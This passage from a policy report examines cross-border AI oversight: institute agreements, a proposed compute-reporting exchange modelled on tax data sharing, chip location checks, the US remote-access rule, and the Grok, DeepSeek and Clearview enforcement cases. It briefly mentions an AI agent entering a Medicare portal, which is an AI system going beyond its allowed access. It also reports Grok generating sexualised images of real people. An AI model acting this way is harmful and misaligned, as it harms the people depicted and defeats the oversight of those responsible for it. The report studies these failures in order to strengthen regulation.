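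### What AI safety institutes have agreed

AI safety institutes already have agreements with each other, but these may not cover the exchange of incident files. On 25 May 2026, Australia and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety and security. Digital Policy Alert's *Australia and United Kingdom signed memorandum of understanding* (2026) describes it as a framework for cooperation and classes it under design and testing standards. Going by that description, the agreement is about studying and testing models, and nothing in it indicates that either side has a right to the other's incident files.

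The memorandum was less than a month old when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. A clause on incident files would have made little difference, because OpenAI had told neither government anything and neither country's institute could have forced the company to hand over its records.

The wider network of institutes has a similar focus. Its ten members, nine countries and the European Commission, are too few to replace IOSCO, but they include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding statement set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. Members planned to share the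 results of their own evaluations where appropriate. They have since tested models together, including a 2025 exercise on how agents handle sensitive information and cybersecurity tasks. None of this obliges an institute to answer a request about an incident. An April 2024 agreement between the American and British institutes also dealt with joint testing and research.

The institutes can't compel anyone to provide information, which limits what they could exchange even under a better agreement. An institute holds mainly what developers choose to show it, often on condition that it keeps the material confidential. If it passed a developer's logs to a foreign regulator and the regulator fined the developer, the developer could stop cooperating, and the institute would lose the access to new models that it needs for testing. An institute would also probably fail the admission check in the securities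 memorandum, because it can't demand records. It may not be able to request help under the US SAFE WEB Act either, which is for foreign agencies with law enforcement or investigative authority.

Giving the institutes compulsory powers would solve this, but developers might be more guarded with testers who could also investigate them, and many of the institutes' staff joined to do research. It would be better for a regulator to request and receive the logs, and for the institute to help it read them. The British and Australian institutes could make a short addition to their memorandum that lets each lend experts to the other country's regulator, bound by that regulator's confidentiality rules. The regulators would still need their own agreement. The EU's AI Office and Australia's planned regulator would be sensible first partners, since the AI Office already has the power to demand logs, and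 the law establishing Australia's regulator could still include the power to collect them for foreign authorities.

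## Sharing information about computing power

A regulator can ask for a developer's logs only once it has a reason to suspect that developer. It could use figures on computing power to spot large AI projects before anything goes wrong, because a big training run occupies thousands of chips for months and several companies keep records of those chips. Tax authorities already send each other data on bank accounts every year without waiting for a request. Governments have no such arrangement for computing power, but under an export rule of November 2026, the United States has started to collect some of the data they would need for one.

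### What can be counted

Different companies hold different figures, and each figure leaves something out.

| Figure | Who has it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Chip makers, server makers, distributors | Where the chips go after a resale |
| Chips installed and electricity used | Data centre operators | Who uses the chips, if the operator only rents out space and power |
| Chip-hours rented (one chip for one hour) | Cloud providers | What the customer ran and how efficiently |
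| Operations in a training run | Developers | Little, but outsiders have to trust the developer |

Electricity use is a poor substitute for the other figures. Tom's Hardware, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), argued that it is "virtually impossible" to tell from power use alone how many AI chips a site holds.

The figures are related by a simple formula:

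operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's H100, a common data centre chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4×10^14 useful operations per second.

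A cloud provider knows the number and model of chips a customer rented, and for how long. It usually doesn't know how heavily the customer used them, so it can calculate only the maximum amount of computation the customer could have run.

### One training run in three countries

Suppose a developer rents H100s from providers in Canada, Norway and Japan, and each supplies 4×10^24 operations over 90 days. One chip at 40% utilisation does 3.1×10^21 operations in that time (about 7.8 million seconds), so each provider needs about 1,290 chips.

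The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Each site stays well below that threshold, but their total of 1.2×10^25 exceeds it. The three governments could find this out by exchanging figures, but not from their own providers alone.

The developer knows the total, and the Act requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. Sharing information between governments is therefore useful mainly for checking on developers that don't report, or that no such law covers.

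The example assumes that a developer can split a training run between distant sites. In ordinary training the chips combine their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. *DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) showed that eight groups of chips could train a small language model about as well while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. That run took about 6×10^22 operations, 1/200 of the total in the example, so it is only modest evidence that the method works at the larger size. Splitting a run would probably also lower utilisation, so the developer would need more chips.

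If a developer is willing to wait, it is easier to train the model in Canada for 90 days, copy it to Norway, continue there and finish in Japan. A copy takes up a few terabytes at most, so the sites need no special connection. The run takes nine months instead of three, and each provider's records still show 4×10^24 operations.

Adding up chip-hours can also mislead. At full speed, 1,290 chips could do 10^25 operations in 90 days, so a government that knew only the chip-hours would put the total for the three sites at up to 3×10^25. The developer might also have trained three separate models, each below the threshold, or used the chips to answer customers' questions. A high total is therefore a reason to ask the developer for its records, but it doesn't prove that the developer broke a rule.

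### How tax authorities exchange bank data

The OECD published its Common Reporting Standard in 2014, at the request of the G20 group of large economies, and the first governments exchanged data under it in 2017. More than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

The process has three stages. In the due diligence stage, a bank finds out where its customers are resident for tax. New customers must declare this, and the bank checks the declaration against its other documents. For older accounts, it searches its records for signs such as a foreign address. If the account belongs to a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must identify the people who control the company.

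The bank then sends its own tax authority a yearly report of each customer's name, address, tax number, balance, and income such as interest and dividends. The authority sends the data to each customer's country of residence within nine months of the end of the year. If a French resident has an account in Singapore, the bank reports it to Singapore's tax authority, which reports it to France.

The countries exchange the data under a tax treaty that limits how the recipient may use it, and other members review whether each country applies the standard properly. The OECD counted 47 million accounts worth about €4.9 trillion in the 2018 exchanges.

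### Where the money went

The best evidence on whether such exchanges work comes from data on bank deposits. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) studies an earlier and weaker measure, the treaties that the G20 pressed tax havens to sign in 2009, under which havens would provide bank information on request. The paper uses central bank statistics collected by the Bank for International Settlements on the deposits that each country's residents held in 13 havens. It compares how deposits in a haven changed after the depositors' country signed a treaty with how they changed for depositors from countries without one. A treaty reduced deposits by about 11%, but the owners mostly seem to have moved the money to havens that had no treaty with their country.

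*Cross-border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (2020), by Casi, Spengel and Stage, used similar data to study the standard itself. It estimated that deposits fell by 11.5% when offshore centres wrote the standard into their own law, and found signs that some money had moved to the United States, which has not joined. A 2019 OECD study by O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer found a larger effect, with deposits in international financial centres falling by 22% on average once automatic exchange began. The OECD study covers a later period, when governments were sending data, which may explain part of the difference.

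These estimates are good evidence that automatic exchange changes behaviour, but they can't show how much more tax people paid. They also miss money held through shell companies, because the statistics record the company's country, not the owner's. The standard covers financial accounts but not property. Bomare and Le Guern Herry, who studied foreign-owned property in Britain, estimated that about a quarter of the money that left the havens went into property.

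According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in data centres elsewhere. If only some countries exchanged data on computing power, customers with something to hide would probably rent from providers in the others.

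They would have less choice than the owners of bank deposits, though. A bank in any territory can open an account for a foreigner, but a large computing site needs thousands of chips, and a few companies design nearly all of the best ones. Countries that control the supply could keep chips from places that don't report, so access to chips could serve as a reward for joining. Chips from a supplier outside the scheme, such as China's Huawei, would be the main gap, as houses are in the tax standard.

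### An equivalent for compute

A compute standard could keep the three stages and change most of the details.

| | Bank accounts | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Banks, brokers, some funds and insurers | Cloud providers, and data centres that host other companies' AI chips |
| Whom they report | Foreign residents, including those behind shell companies | Large customers, their ultimate parent companies and anyone they resell to |
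| What they report | Balance and income | Chip model, chip-hours and location |
| Minimum | None for a person's new account | 10^24 operations in a quarter, counted at peak speed |
| How often governments exchange | Yearly | Quarterly |
| Who receives the data | The customer's country of residence | A joint office that adds up the figures |

The reporting minimum in the table equals about 130 H100s running for 90 days, so most universities and small companies would fall below it. At 40% utilisation, a customer could get up to 4×10^23 useful operations from each provider each quarter without appearing in a report. The developer in the example would need 30 providers to hide its run in one quarter, or ten if the run took nine months. Either would be possible but awkward and expensive.

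Yearly exchange of information about computing power would be too slow. Tax data about a January payment can reach the other country 20 months later, which does little harm because the tax is still due. A 90-day training run would have ended long before then, and the model might already be in use.

Information about computing power has to go to a different recipient than information about bank accounts, because governments have different motives in the two cases. France wants to know about its residents' accounts in Singapore because it can tax them. But a government that learns that its own leading developer has rented chips in three countries may be pleased and tell nobody. If those countries sent their figures only to the developer's home government, no one else would see the total. A joint office could add up the figures and alert all members when a company passes an agreed threshold.

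### Finding the real customer

The hardest part of this design is identifying the customer. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a company in Malaysia, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. In such a chain, YTL could truthfully report Speedmatrix as its customer without naming Alibaba.

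Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that data centre operators had given his ministry no details about their customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that operators had never had to disclose this and that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Operators that rent out only space and power may not know who the final users are.

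Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers do the same for customers who rent very large amounts of compute. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. A narrower duty exists for chips that go to China. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse applications for certain chips and began judging them individually (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions cover how the recipient screens its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

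Automatic exchange would require each provider to collect a declaration from every large customer, in which the customer names its ultimate parent and states whether it is buying for someone else. The provider would check this against company registers and the source of the payments. All providers would also need to use the same identifier, such as the 20-character code that companies already use in financial markets. Otherwise, three subsidiaries with different names would look like three small customers. A determined customer could still lie by using a shell company that looks independent, as people do with banks. But authorities could prosecute the false declaration, and an unknown company would find it harder to explain renting 1,290 chips than making a bank deposit.

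### Trade secrets and military computing

Developers would have good reason to object to the exchange. A competitor that knew how many chips a company rented, and when, could estimate the size of the company's next model and perhaps its release date. Governments with AI companies of their own might pass the information on to them. The provider would also reveal its customer list.

Most of this information need not leave the country where the provider is. Before sending its figures to the joint office, each national authority could replace each customer's identifier with a code generated with a secret key that the authorities share but the office does not have. A company would get the same code everywhere, so the office could add up each company's chip-hours without knowing its name. The authorities would look up the name only if the total passed the threshold. They would also report chip-hours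 in broad bands instead of exact numbers. This would protect companies below the threshold quite well, but members would still learn roughly how much compute the largest developers use.

Military computing is the most serious limit on what countries would share. The tax standard exempts accounts that belong to governments, because governments have no tax to evade. A similar exemption in a compute standard would leave a much larger gap, since armed forces may run some of the most dangerous systems. But governments would be unlikely to join if they had to tell rivals about their weapons research. The American rule of November is based on the fear that Chinese companies will use rented chips to help China's armed forces and intelligence services, and the United States would not give China equivalent information about its own forces and services.

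A workable standard would probably exempt sites that a defence ministry owns or uses exclusively, but cover military contractors when they rent chips on the open market. Members could be asked to declare how many chips they have exempted, without saying where the chips are or what they are used for. Some would refuse even that, so members could use the exchange to see large commercial projects but would learn almost nothing from it about an arms race.

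### Checking where the chips are

Records of sales and rentals are of little use if someone has secretly moved the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to check where advanced chips are after export. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows checks through facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chip.

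A signal check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the message and reply have covered at most 1,000 kilometres in total, and the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip is still somewhere near Johor, because a reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without copying the key or putting it in another device near the server.

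Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, so the account is weak evidence that the method would work on millions of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that the checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible if the chip reveals only a distance, though customers abroad may not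 trust an American agency's assurances.

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed.

Location checks would help against smuggling but not against hidden customers. If the report about Johor is right, the chips that Speedmatrix ran for Alibaba would have passed every location check, because they were at their recorded location.

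Other proposals aim to verify what chips have been used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to provide a training record that accounts for them. The inspectors could then rerun parts of the recorded training to check it. This would show whether three sites had worked on one model or three, but it requires secure chips and inspectors whom all sides trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested.

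### The American rule of 16 November 2026

The United States has used its control over exports of American chips to go further than any other country in asking who rents computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) became public on 16 November and took effect on 19 November. Two of its parts matter for information about computing power.

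| | Data centres anywhere outside the US | Five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| When a supplier needs a licence | It knows the data centre gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries a large amount of compute | It ships advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to or within the country |
| Main exemption | Systems that only recommend products or content | Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States |
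| Condition of the exemption | A filing with the Bureau | Monthly reports to the Bureau |

The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists 24 embargoed countries, while TechCrunch counted 22. A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a restricted country, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The Bureau chose the five countries because it sees a higher risk there that chips will end up with forbidden users, and it can add others. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

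"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 750 H100s. TechCrunch gave the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule limits capacity but not how long the customer uses it. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations.

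If the developer in the earlier example were Chinese, each of the three sites, with 1,290 chips, would exceed the limit. The developer could try using six sites with 645 chips each. But the rule adds together data centres whose networks let them share work as one, which probably covers sites training one model at the same time. It is less clear whether this covers sites that train the model one after another. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule is also unclear on whether a data centre must add up the capacity it gives to separate restricted customers. If the developer were French, this part of the rule would not apply, however large the training run.

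The rule also applies when a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centres a commercial reason to collect the information that Malaysia's ministry lacks, because they may not get chips without it.

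The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that later starts providing compute above the limit to a restricted company needs a licence, even if the chips never move and someone else imported them. Data centres that were doing so before the rule must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Katten notes that the text is inconsistent about recommendation systems, since the preamble lets them continue without a licence for only 90 days while the rule itself exempts them.

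The rule's legal basis is open to question. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau used to say that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it the power to control remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore strike down part of the rule. The Bureau now says that an older control already applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's compute. Nvidia had earlier told cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report that The Vanguard USA cites, which shows how closely companies follow a threshold once they know it.

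The most regular data comes from the exemption for American companies in the five countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what a supplier must report by the first business day of the following month: the companies in the transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its processing performance, the quantity and the date. Licence applications will add information about other buyers, and a supplier that uses the exemption for recommendation systems must name the customer and the capacity involved. The Bureau will learn a good deal about who receives chips but much less about who rents them by the hour. The reports do not show how many operations were used to train a model.

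All of this goes to Washington, and the five countries have no stated right to see it. American tax law works similarly. Since 2010 the United States has threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on certain American income unless they report their American customers, but it sends back less information than it receives. This approach works quickly because it needs no treaty, but it gives other governments little reason to help beyond the rule's threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion.

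Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, as Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported on 12 November. Johari has since said that the chip count will cover only chips under US export controls. The government expects to table its data centre bill in 2027. Johari said the American authorities "can always check with the government for us to confirm", which amounts to sharing information on request.

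The two governments could go further and compare their figures every quarter. If American records show that suppliers shipped 10,000 chips of one model to Malaysia, and Malaysian data centres report 8,000, both governments would know that 2,000 are unaccounted for. Neither would have to name a customer to find the gap. To trace the missing chips they would need serial numbers, which American suppliers do not have to include in their monthly reports, and Johari has not said whether Malaysia will ask for them.

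## Investigating and enforcing across borders

Chip records and an agent's logs can show a regulator what a developer did, but they don't make the developer stop. A regulator can send inspectors to a domestic company that ignores an order. It can also issue an order to a foreign company, but it needs someone else to carry it out, such as the company's own government, an app store or the company itself. Regulators have had mixed results with this in disputes with the AI companies xAI, DeepSeek and Clearview AI.

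### Making a rule and carrying it out

International law separates the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. A country may usually apply its laws to conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, and competition authorities have fined foreign cartels on this basis for decades. But the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. An Italian regulator may therefore fine a company in Hangzhou, but Italian officials can't search its offices or seize its bank account there.

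Gowling WLG's *Reaching Europe From The Gulf* (2026) explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a company with no European office if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Having a website that Europeans can open does not by itself bring a company under the GDPR.

Collecting a fine from such a company is much harder. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, and the model statute that most US states use for foreign money judgments excludes fines. So a European regulator can usually collect only from assets in Europe.

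| Measure | What makes it work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Apply domestic law to effects at home | The company wants to keep its customers there | The company denies that the law applies |
| Require a local representative | The representative can be punished or has money | The representative is little more than a postal address |
| Order the service withdrawn | App stores and internet providers obey | Users disguise their location or already have the model |
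| Impose a fine | The company has assets within reach | Foreign courts won't collect it |
| Ask the home regulator to act | It has the power and agrees with the aim | The home government objects |

The EU AI Act requires non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, though it exempts most open-source models. The regulator can write to the representative but may not be able to fine it. In *Rondón v LexisNexis* (2021), the High Court in London held that people can't sue a company's GDPR representative for the company's breaches.

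### Grok

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI (now SpaceXAI), to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children.

Authorities reacted within days, mostly on their own. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to reply and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. The European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized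 deepfakes*) and later opened an investigation. French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February alongside Europol, the EU's police agency (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026).

By then xAI had restricted the feature in countries where such images are illegal. Separate pressure from several governments had changed the product within weeks, so Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* goes too far when it argues that governments could not have stopped Grok without effective coordination. It also argues that the company did the minimum each country required, and the changes had gaps. British law protects people in Britain from illegal content, so it offers little help to a woman in Leeds if someone makes and shares a picture of her in a country with no such law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over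 illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters tests in which Grok still produced sexualised images after users said that the subjects did not consent.

The formal cases have moved slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October with no provisional finding. By then Ofcom had dropped the part about protecting children from pornography, because X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see it. The Commission's investigation was also pending in early December. According to Vergnolle, X has published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, and none of them assessed Grok.

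Ofcom got one of its clearest results in a case where it had no legal power to act. A gap in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating how people made images in the separate Grok app. But after talks with Ofcom, the company behind the app stopped people from using it to make images of real people in revealing clothes, and later blocked pornographic images for users with British internet addresses. A company that wants to stay in a country may prefer to make such changes before parliament closes the gap.

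France needed help from the United States to investigate X and apparently did not get it. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had refused to assist the French investigation, in a letter calling it an attempt to regulate "a public square" contrary to the First Amendment (Reuters' *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk’s X*). The Paris prosecutors said they knew of no such letter. They said the suspected offences included complicity in distributing child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes (Reuters' *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*).

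The two descriptions differ partly because the case covers so much. It began in 2025 with suspected manipulation of X's algorithms and later expanded to include the deepfakes. An American official can easily present the algorithm allegations as a dispute about speech. Sexual images of children are illegal in both countries, so the United States would have found it harder to refuse a separate request limited to those images.

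Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who can issue a warrant with the same effect as placing him under formal investigation in person (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). France can therefore continue the case without him, but it must rely on evidence it can obtain.

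Ireland has had an easier time because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. In November 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people that its Grok Bot agent had collected, and X confirmed it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* mentions a similar suspension in 2024.

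### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company which personal data it collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training, and gave it 20 days to answer. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores on 29 January.

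DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely unsatisfactory. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data at once and opened an investigation. Press reports at the time said that the website and existing copies of the app still worked in Italy, so the order did more to keep out new users than to protect existing ones.

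Other authorities acted separately. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had given too little attention to Korean privacy law and suspended new downloads in February 2025. The Korean regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without proper consent. The company changed its practices, and downloads resumed in late April.

DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea but denied Italy's authority. The Korean regulator's offer of a way back into the app stores may have made a difference. DeepSeek may also have feared that accepting the GDPR in Italy would expose it to claims in every EU country. Market size doesn't explain the difference, since Italy has more people than South Korea.

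Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app or make its data transfers to China lawful. DeepSeek did neither, so in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after consulting authorities in three other German states. Apple and Google had to consider the report, but it did not require them to remove the app.

DeepSeek later became more willing to deal with Italian officials. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after the company made binding promises to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can produce false information. Clearer warnings were easy to add, but keeping Italian data out of China might have required DeepSeek to rebuild its service.

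### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the web and sells police a search engine for them. In 2023 it said its database held more than 30 billion images. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed an order to delete French residents' data. The fines total about €96 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of them.

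Britain's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. A tribunal decided in October 2023 that British data law did not apply, and a higher tribunal reversed that decision two years later. The case reached the Court of Appeal in October 2026, where the main issue was how far the law applies abroad (Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*).

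Clearview argues that the law covers foreign companies only if they monitor people's behaviour themselves, and that it only supplies a tool. The commissioner replies that collecting and organising the photographs is monitoring. Clearview's lawyer said that 190 of its 236 clients were police, federal investigative or military bodies (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, a campaign group, argues that serving foreign police does not exempt the company (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The commissioner's reading seems more workable, because under Clearview's, two companies could avoid the law if one collected the photographs and the other watched the people in them.

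British courts have therefore spent years considering whether the commissioner has the power to make the order. If he wins, he will still have to collect the fine from a company with no British office. Clearview says that deleting the data would put it out of business, which gives it a strong reason to keep refusing.

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia ruled against Clearview on a similar question in February 2026. According to Borden Ladner Gervais' *Beyond BC* (2026), the court accepted that systematically collecting residents' data can bring a foreign company under the province's law, even after the company has stopped doing business there.

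American courts have had more effect on Clearview. In 2022 it settled an Illinois lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. An Illinois judge can punish a breach, so Clearview has much more reason to keep that promise. Lawsuits at home do not always win much for victims, though. In 2026 a federal appeals court threw out another settlement and called its benefits to people across the country "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

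| | Grok | DeepSeek | Clearview AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authorities did | Investigations, temporary blocks, a police search and an order to preserve documents | Italian order to stop processing data; Korean suspension; German report to app stores | Fines and deletion orders |
| Did they coordinate? | Little in January; Europol supported the French search | Consultation within Germany, but Italy and South Korea acted separately | Joint investigations in Canada and between Britain and Australia; separate EU fines |
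| Did the company obey? | Partly, with restrictions that varied by country | Fully in South Korea; partly in Italy | Mostly not |

Coordination among regulators does not explain which companies complied. Regulators worked together most on Clearview, which complied least, probably because it had few foreign customers to lose. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that working together saves regulators effort without making up for a lack of leverage.

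### Tools for joint work

Under the GDPR, a company with a European headquarters deals mainly with one lead authority, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the others. If the others object and the authorities can't agree, a board of all of them decides. In 2023 that board overruled the Irish regulator and required it to fine Meta, and the fine was €1.2 billion. Clearview and DeepSeek had no European headquarters and so no lead authority. Each national regulator could act immediately but had to build its own case.

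The authorities that oversee an international bank form a standing group called a supervisory college. The supervisor from the bank's home country chairs it, supervisors from other countries report what they see locally, and all of them compare risks and plan inspections. In the EU, they must also try to agree on how much capital the bank needs, and the European Banking Authority can settle the dispute if they fail.

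A college of supervisors works well only if its members can see the whole company. Several countries formed one in the late 1980s for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, because no single authority supervised the entire bank. The bank still hid huge losses until regulators closed it in July 1991. The following year, the Basel Committee of bank supervisors recommended that one home authority supervise each international bank as a whole, and that other countries restrict or refuse banks without such supervision.

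A college of regulators for a large AI developer could meet every few months to compare incident reports and agree on who will ask the company about each issue. An American authority would be the natural chair for most leading developers, but no federal authority has general power to demand their records. The EU's AI Office could chair in the meantime, though it would see only what the company does in Europe and would have to ask for information about its other operations.

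Joint investigation teams go further by letting police and prosecutors from several countries exchange evidence without a formal request for each item, once they have signed an agreement for a particular case. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine used one to investigate the shooting down of flight MH17 in 2014. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022, but they remained at large. Countries also need a criminal case to form such a team.

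Regulators can investigate jointly without involving the police. The British and Canadian privacy commissioners jointly investigated a data breach at the genetic testing company 23andMe and published their findings together in June 2025. They gathered the facts once, then each acted under its own country's law. The British commissioner fined the company £2.31 million, but the Canadian commissioner had no power to fine. The British and Australian commissioners had earlier investigated Clearview jointly. In 2024 the Australian commissioner decided not to pursue Clearview further, although the company had not shown that it had obeyed the deletion order.

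Small regulators could also share technical experts, since few can afford a team that understands how a model's safeguards work. One group could test a chatbot in several languages and give every participating authority the same prompts, outputs and dates. The company would find this shared evidence harder to dismiss than a different experiment from each authority.

Authorities could save more time by recognising each other's findings of fact. Ofcom found that unverified accounts could see pornography on X in certain circumstances. In September, Ireland's media regulator opened an investigation into X's age checks, according to The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026). The Irish regulator could accept Ofcom's test results as evidence and still decide for itself whether X had broken the Irish code. Accepting another authority's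 legal conclusions would be riskier, because the laws differ and the company may not have had a chance to defend itself under the second authority's law.

### The AI Office's information requests

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, and it sent information requests to developers that month. Under the AI Act, each formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the answers are not enough, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

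The AI Office's questions to developers may be more useful to foreign regulators than the answers, which the office must keep confidential. If the office published its standard questions, a regulator in Nairobi or Canberra could ask the same developers those questions, knowing they had already collected the information. A developer could still refuse to answer, but it would have trouble claiming that the information was impossible to collect.

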